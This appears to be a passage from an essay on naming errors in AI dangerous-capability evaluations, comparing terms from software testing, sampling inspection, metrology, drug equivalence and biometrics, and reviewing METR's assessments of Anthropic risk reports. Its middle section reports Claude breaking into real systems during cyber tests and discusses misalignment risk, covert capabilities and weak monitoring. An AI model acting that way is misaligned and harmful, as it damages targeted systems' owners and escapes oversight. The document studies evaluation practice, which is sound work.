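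The critics also alleged that poor elicitation was making models look weaker than they were, which they called under-elicitation rather than a false negative. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a score of 0.24 and its predecessor 0.21. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from that predecessor. Anthropic had cautioned in its report that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's, which is reasonable if the two used different software around the model. But if METR's software was better, the gap was due to under-elicitation.

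Google DeepMind first reported that its model scored about 0.15 on the company's only AI research test, then revised the score to about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. This underestimate counts as a missed capability only if the danger threshold lies between the two scores. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it did, because the company had not said what score would indicate danger.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

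METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, examined Anthropic's models and risk reports several times in 2026, with varying access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. It found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR also wrote an updated review, which anticipated changes to the public report.

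In June, METR (2026) published the results of a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR had black-box access and a little additional information from Anthropic. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks. A test can show such a limit only if it includes tasks that the model cannot do but that are still easier than the dangerous work.

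METR still judged that Mythos 5 was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on what Anthropic had told it. If that judgement was wrong, METR also missed a capability, but it had warned readers that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

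The October review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

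Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods were sensitive enough to reveal a higher risk. Anthropic might therefore have reached the same conclusion if the risk had been high.

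METR's agreement also depends on Anthropic not having missed a major capability. Anthropic argues in part that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing. METR loses its main reason for thinking the risk was low if that claim is wrong, and will lose it anyway as models improve.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports Charnock and colleagues' argument that outsiders with little access will overlook problems, although this case concerns monitoring rather than a capability test.

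Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. Even so, if developers can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable on average than all those that outsiders write.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment, including access to a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the risk is high. Of all these reviews, this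 one comes closest to alleging a missed capability.

Readers have no good way to check METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access might therefore have reached a different conclusion, and the public could not tell which was right.

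Wide access also doesn't guarantee that a developer's answers are true. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, METR acknowledged that it had assumed the company made many of its claims in good faith, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

### A miss found while preparing files for METR

Preparing records for outside evaluators can reveal an error before the evaluators read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company disclosed three such incidents in July 2026. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus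 4.6.

CAISI calls the cheats its own search might have missed "false negatives", and the term would also fit the fourth incident. The search was for events and did not measure a capability, so this false negative does not show that Anthropic had underrated the model.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding them again serves as a positive control, but a small one. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident, independently, would still catch all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than any that remain, since Anthropic had already found them once.

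All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Outside evaluators can therefore cause harm as well as detect it. The risk is greatest when they test unrestricted versions of a model, which they need to do to avoid missing capabilities.

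### Two opposite meanings of "conservative"

Evaluators can call a test "conservative" instead of using "positive" and "negative", but that word can also have opposite meanings. The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses "conservatively biased" for evaluations that tend to miss capabilities, while Anthropic's 2023 policy used "overly conservative" for tests that raise false alarms.

Both uses of "conservative" are ordinary. A scientist who is conservative about a model's ability credits it only with what it has demonstrated, which gives a low estimate. An engineer who is conservative about a hazard plans for the worst plausible case, which gives a high one. Suppose the evidence suggests that a model would succeed at an attack between 2% and 8% of the time, and the threshold is 5%. The scientist would use 2% and clear the model, while the engineer would use 8% and flag it.

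Statisticians use "conservative" differently, for a test whose true Type I error rate is below its stated limit. The test described earlier ran 299 trials, presumed the model safe and raised an alarm only after seven or more successes. A model exactly at the 1% threshold would set off this alarm about 3% of the time, below the 5% limit, so a statistician would call the test conservative. Yet 61% of the time, the test would clear a model with a 2% success rate, twice the threshold.

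A developer that reports "conservative assumptions" may therefore have made either false positives or false negatives less likely. If it says whether its estimates probably overstate or understate the model's ability, outsiders will know which error to look for.

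## Names that do not reverse: software testing, inspection and identity checks

Software testers, factory inspectors and border guards also decide whether to let something through, and they can wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it. All three fields name these errors after the decision or its consequence, so a reader can understand the names without knowing which result counts as positive. Several of these names would suit dangerous-capability evaluations, with some limits.

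### False-pass and false-fail

Programmers usually run automated tests after changing a program. If the tests miss a fault, the result is a false-pass. If they report a fault that doesn't exist, it is a false-fail. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms* is the American member board's version of the glossary from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies testers. It lists "false-pass" as a synonym for the older term "false-negative", and "false-fail" as a synonym for "false-positive". The tests look for defects, so a positive result is bad news, as it is in most writing about dangerous capabilities.

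Not all programmers follow the glossary. Epic Web's *Writing Tests That Fail*, an article by a programming teacher, uses "false positive" for a faulty test that passes. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that a false negative is the worse error when a tool searches for defects, because a defect goes unnoticed. For a tool that measures how much of a program the tests have run, a false positive is worse, because the developer may take credit for testing code that no test has run.

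"False-pass" avoids that problem but inherits the double meaning of "pass". The *Glossary of software testing terms* from imbus reproduces ISTQB's definition, under which a test has passed if the actual result matches the expected one. In a hacking exercise, the person who wrote the task may expect the attack to work, while a developer hoping to rule out the capability expects it to fail, so they would use "false-pass" for opposite errors.

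The Made of Bugs blog post *Test suites as classifiers* replaces "false positive" and "false negative", which it calls "very prone to confusion and parity errors", with "false alarm" and "missed alarm". These names carry over easily to AI, since an alarm is bad news in both fields. The post also suggests ways to estimate how often each error happens. A change that programmers later have to undo was probably a missed alarm. If they usually respond to a failing test by editing the test rather than the program, the test probably raises many false alarms.

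An AI developer could keep a similar record of how many alarms led to safeguards and how many led to a revised test or threshold. Readers would need to interpret the record carefully, because a developer might also revise a threshold to avoid the cost of safeguards.

### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

An inspector who can't check every item in a batch checks a sample, and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch, and producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains plans for balancing these risks, and the Bell telephone system used those plans for its equipment.

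In one of their examples, a batch contains 1,000 parts, and the consumer wants little chance of accepting a batch in which 3% are defective. The inspector checks 170 parts and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. A batch with 3% defective parts is accepted 10% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. Normally only 0.45% of the factory's parts are defective, and batches of that quality fail 4.2% of the time, which is the producer's risk. When a batch fails, someone checks all the remaining parts.

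Other plans give the consumer the same protection:

| Parts in the sample | Defects allowed | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk | Average number of parts checked per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 10% | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 10% | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | 10% | Under 0.1% | 325 |

The smallest sample leads to the most work, because more than a quarter of good batches fail and need a full check.

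In a capability test, each attempt at a harmful task corresponds to an inspected part, and each success to a defect. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan that samples 52 parts and allows up to three defects. Suppose an evaluator uses this plan and sets the threshold at a 12% success rate. A model exactly at the threshold has an 11.5% chance of being cleared (the consumer's risk), and a model that succeeds 3% of the time has a 7% chance of setting off the alarm (the producer's risk). Neither name depends on which result is called positive or which hypothesis is the null.

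The numbers do depend on the threshold. The same plan has a 62% chance of clearing a model that succeeds 6% of the time. If the developer lowered the threshold to 6% without changing the test, the consumer's risk would rise from 11.5% to 62%.

People also calculate consumer's risk in different ways. In the earlier example of 100 models, the test cleared 83, including two of the ten dangerous ones. Dodge and Romig measure how often a bad batch gets through, which here is 2 in 10, or 20%. The formula in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to checking products and instruments against specifications, gives the share of all items that are both bad and accepted, which is 2 in 100, or 2%. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), written for testing laboratories, defines a similar "global risk" as the average probability that an accepted item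 is bad, which is 2 in 83, or 2.4%. A developer could therefore report the same two misses as a risk of 20% or 2%.

The names are also imprecise about who bears the cost. OIML explains that "consumer's risk" got its name because a consumer often pays for the mistake. Dodge and Romig use "consumer" for anyone who receives the product after inspection, even another department of the same factory. They also expect consumers to bear the cost of checking failed batches through higher prices, so the consumer pays for some of the producer's risk too.

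The word "consumer" fits AI less well, because a model's consumer is its user, and a user who wants to build a weapon benefits when a test misses a dangerous capability. The weapon's victims may never have used the model.

### Guarded acceptance and guarded rejection

Measurement specialists also have clearer terms for what AI developers call "conservative". In guarded acceptance, an inspector accepts an item only if its measured value is within the limit by some margin, called a guard band. In guarded rejection, the inspector rejects an item only if its measured value is beyond the limit by some margin. OIML illustrates guarded rejection with speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only when the radar shows 107 km/h or more.

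Suppose a capability threshold is a score of 50 and the standard uncertainty is four points. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty, or eight points. Under guarded acceptance, the evaluator clears only models that score 42 or less, which makes missed capabilities rarer. Under guarded rejection, the evaluator raises the alarm only at 58 or more, which makes false alarms rarer. A developer could call either rule "conservative", but the term "guarded acceptance" refers only to the first.

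ILAC also describes a rule with four results. With these numbers, a score below 42 is a pass, 42 to 50 a conditional pass, 50 to 58 a conditional fail, and above 58 a fail. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, the model could be a conditional pass or a conditional fail.

A guard band doesn't solve under-elicitation. OIML assumes that whoever took the measurement has already corrected for all recognized significant systematic effects. AI evaluators may know that their elicitation is imperfect without knowing how much it lowers the score. If imperfect elicitation lowers the score by 15 points, a model that should score 55 will score 40, and the evaluator will clear it despite the guard band.

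### Drugs that count as equivalent

The maker of a generic drug normally has to show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. Regulators presume that the two products differ until the company shows otherwise. *The Two One-Sided Tests Procedure Vs. the Power Approach*, a 1987 paper by Donald Schuirmann, derives this presumption from the purpose of the study. The company wants to conclude that the products are equivalent, so equivalence is the claim that needs evidence.

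The company has to reject two null hypotheses, one that its product delivers too little and one that it delivers too much. The usual limits are 80% and 125% of the original, and each test caps the Type I error rate at 5%. A product exactly at either limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of being declared equivalent, which protects the patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended this procedure in 1992, according to its 2001 guidance, which it replaced in May 2026 with *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*.

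Good drugs can fail under this rule. If a study estimates the ratio between the products with a standard error of about 10%, a generic identical to the original has only a 44% chance of passing. With four times as many participants, the standard error halves and the chance rises above 99%. A drug at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, even in a larger study.

This error has no short name that everyone uses, but "wrongly declared equivalent" is clear. The statistical label is less helpful. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* treats consumer's risk as a Type II error, whereas the error that harms patients here is Type I. The older names for a wrongly reassuring result differ in all four fields:

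| Field | Name based on the decision or its consequence | Older name for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing (ISTQB) | False-pass | False negative |
| Measurement (OIML) | False acceptance | False positive |
| Batch inspection (NIST) | Consumer's risk | Type II error |
| Drug equivalence | Wrongly declared equivalent | Type I error |

The EU code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models depends on a comparable claim, except that only the upper limit matters. In the earlier example, a new model counted as materially riskier if it was five percentage points better than the reference model. A regulator could presume that the new model is that much better and allow a 5% chance of wrongly declaring it similar.

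If each model answers 200 questions, the new model must score at least 3.2 points below the reference to qualify. An equally able model would qualify only 26% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the new model could score up to 2.4 points above the reference and still qualify, and an equally able model would qualify 94% of the time. In both cases, a model that is five points better would qualify 5% of the time.

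### Identity checks: the match and the decision

A phone makes a false acceptance when it unlocks for a stranger and a false rejection when it fails to unlock for its owner. The international standard for testing biometric systems, ISO/IEC 19795-1, distinguishes these errors from false matches and false non-matches, which are mistakes in comparing two samples, such as fingerprints.

The error rates for single comparisons can differ a good deal from those for the phone's final decisions. If a stranger's fingerprint has a 0.1% chance of matching on each try and the phone allows three independent tries, the chance of a false acceptance is about 0.3%. If the sensor can't read the owner's finger, the phone rejects the owner without comparing anything.

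The effect of a false match also depends on what the system is for. On a phone, it unlocks the device for a stranger. At a border where a camera compares travellers with a list of wanted people, it stops an innocent traveller, and a false non-match lets a wanted person through. Like "false positive", the term "false match" describes what the system detected, but readers can't tell from it whether the mistake was reassuring.

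AI developers also assess what a model can do and then decide whether to release it, and they can get either one wrong while getting the other right. Anthropic could have been right to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections even if its tests had understated the model's ability. If OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra proved inadequate, the release would be a false acceptance even though the tests had missed nothing. "False acceptance" therefore suits a wrong release decision better than a wrong test result, for which "missed capability" is clearer.

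### A reporting line for AI developers

Testing laboratories already have to explain how they reach a verdict. ILAC quotes the requirements from ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratory competence. When a customer asks whether an item meets a specification, the laboratory must clearly define the decision rule and, unless the specification contains one, agree on it with the customer. It must document the rule, taking into account the risk of false acceptance and false rejection. Its report must identify the results the verdict covers, the specification and, normally, the rule. In one of ILAC's sample statements, an instrument passes "with a global false accept risk of less than or equal to 2%".

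AI developers could adapt this practice by publishing five items with each clearance. The format below is a proposal, filled in for an imaginary model that failed all of 299 independent attempts:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Without safeguards, the model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at these attacks |
| Threshold | 1% of attempts, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Wrong result, in words | The model succeeds in 1% or more of attempts, but the developer has cleared it |
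| Estimated rate | By chance, the test clears a model exactly at the threshold 5% of the time; no estimate for under-elicitation |
| Who bears it | Owners and users of the systems that attackers target |

A second line could describe the false alarm, which would mostly harm the developer and its legitimate users. Developers following the EU code already have to provide capability levels and a justification, but not an error rate.

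Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13 simulated attacks, and this result shows why the threshold and the rate should be stated together. A model exactly at Google DeepMind's critical level would also fail all 13 about 5% of the time if that level meant completing 20% of such attacks, but 51% of the time if it meant completing 5%. To fill in the line, the company would have to choose a success rate or explain that its conclusion rests mainly on other evidence.

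Every developer could end up writing "the public" for the last item as a matter of routine, but the item would still draw attention to a difference from laboratory work. ILAC reasons that a laboratory's customer takes the risk of a wrong verdict because the customer specifies the decision rule. An AI developer usually chooses the rule itself, while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator could take the customer's place and agree to the rule on those people's behalf.

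ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes the measurement, because the same measurement can lead to acceptance with one guard band and rejection with a wider one. An AI developer that chose its threshold after seeing the scores could fill in the first four items to make its model appear safe. The line should therefore include the date on which the developer set the threshold.
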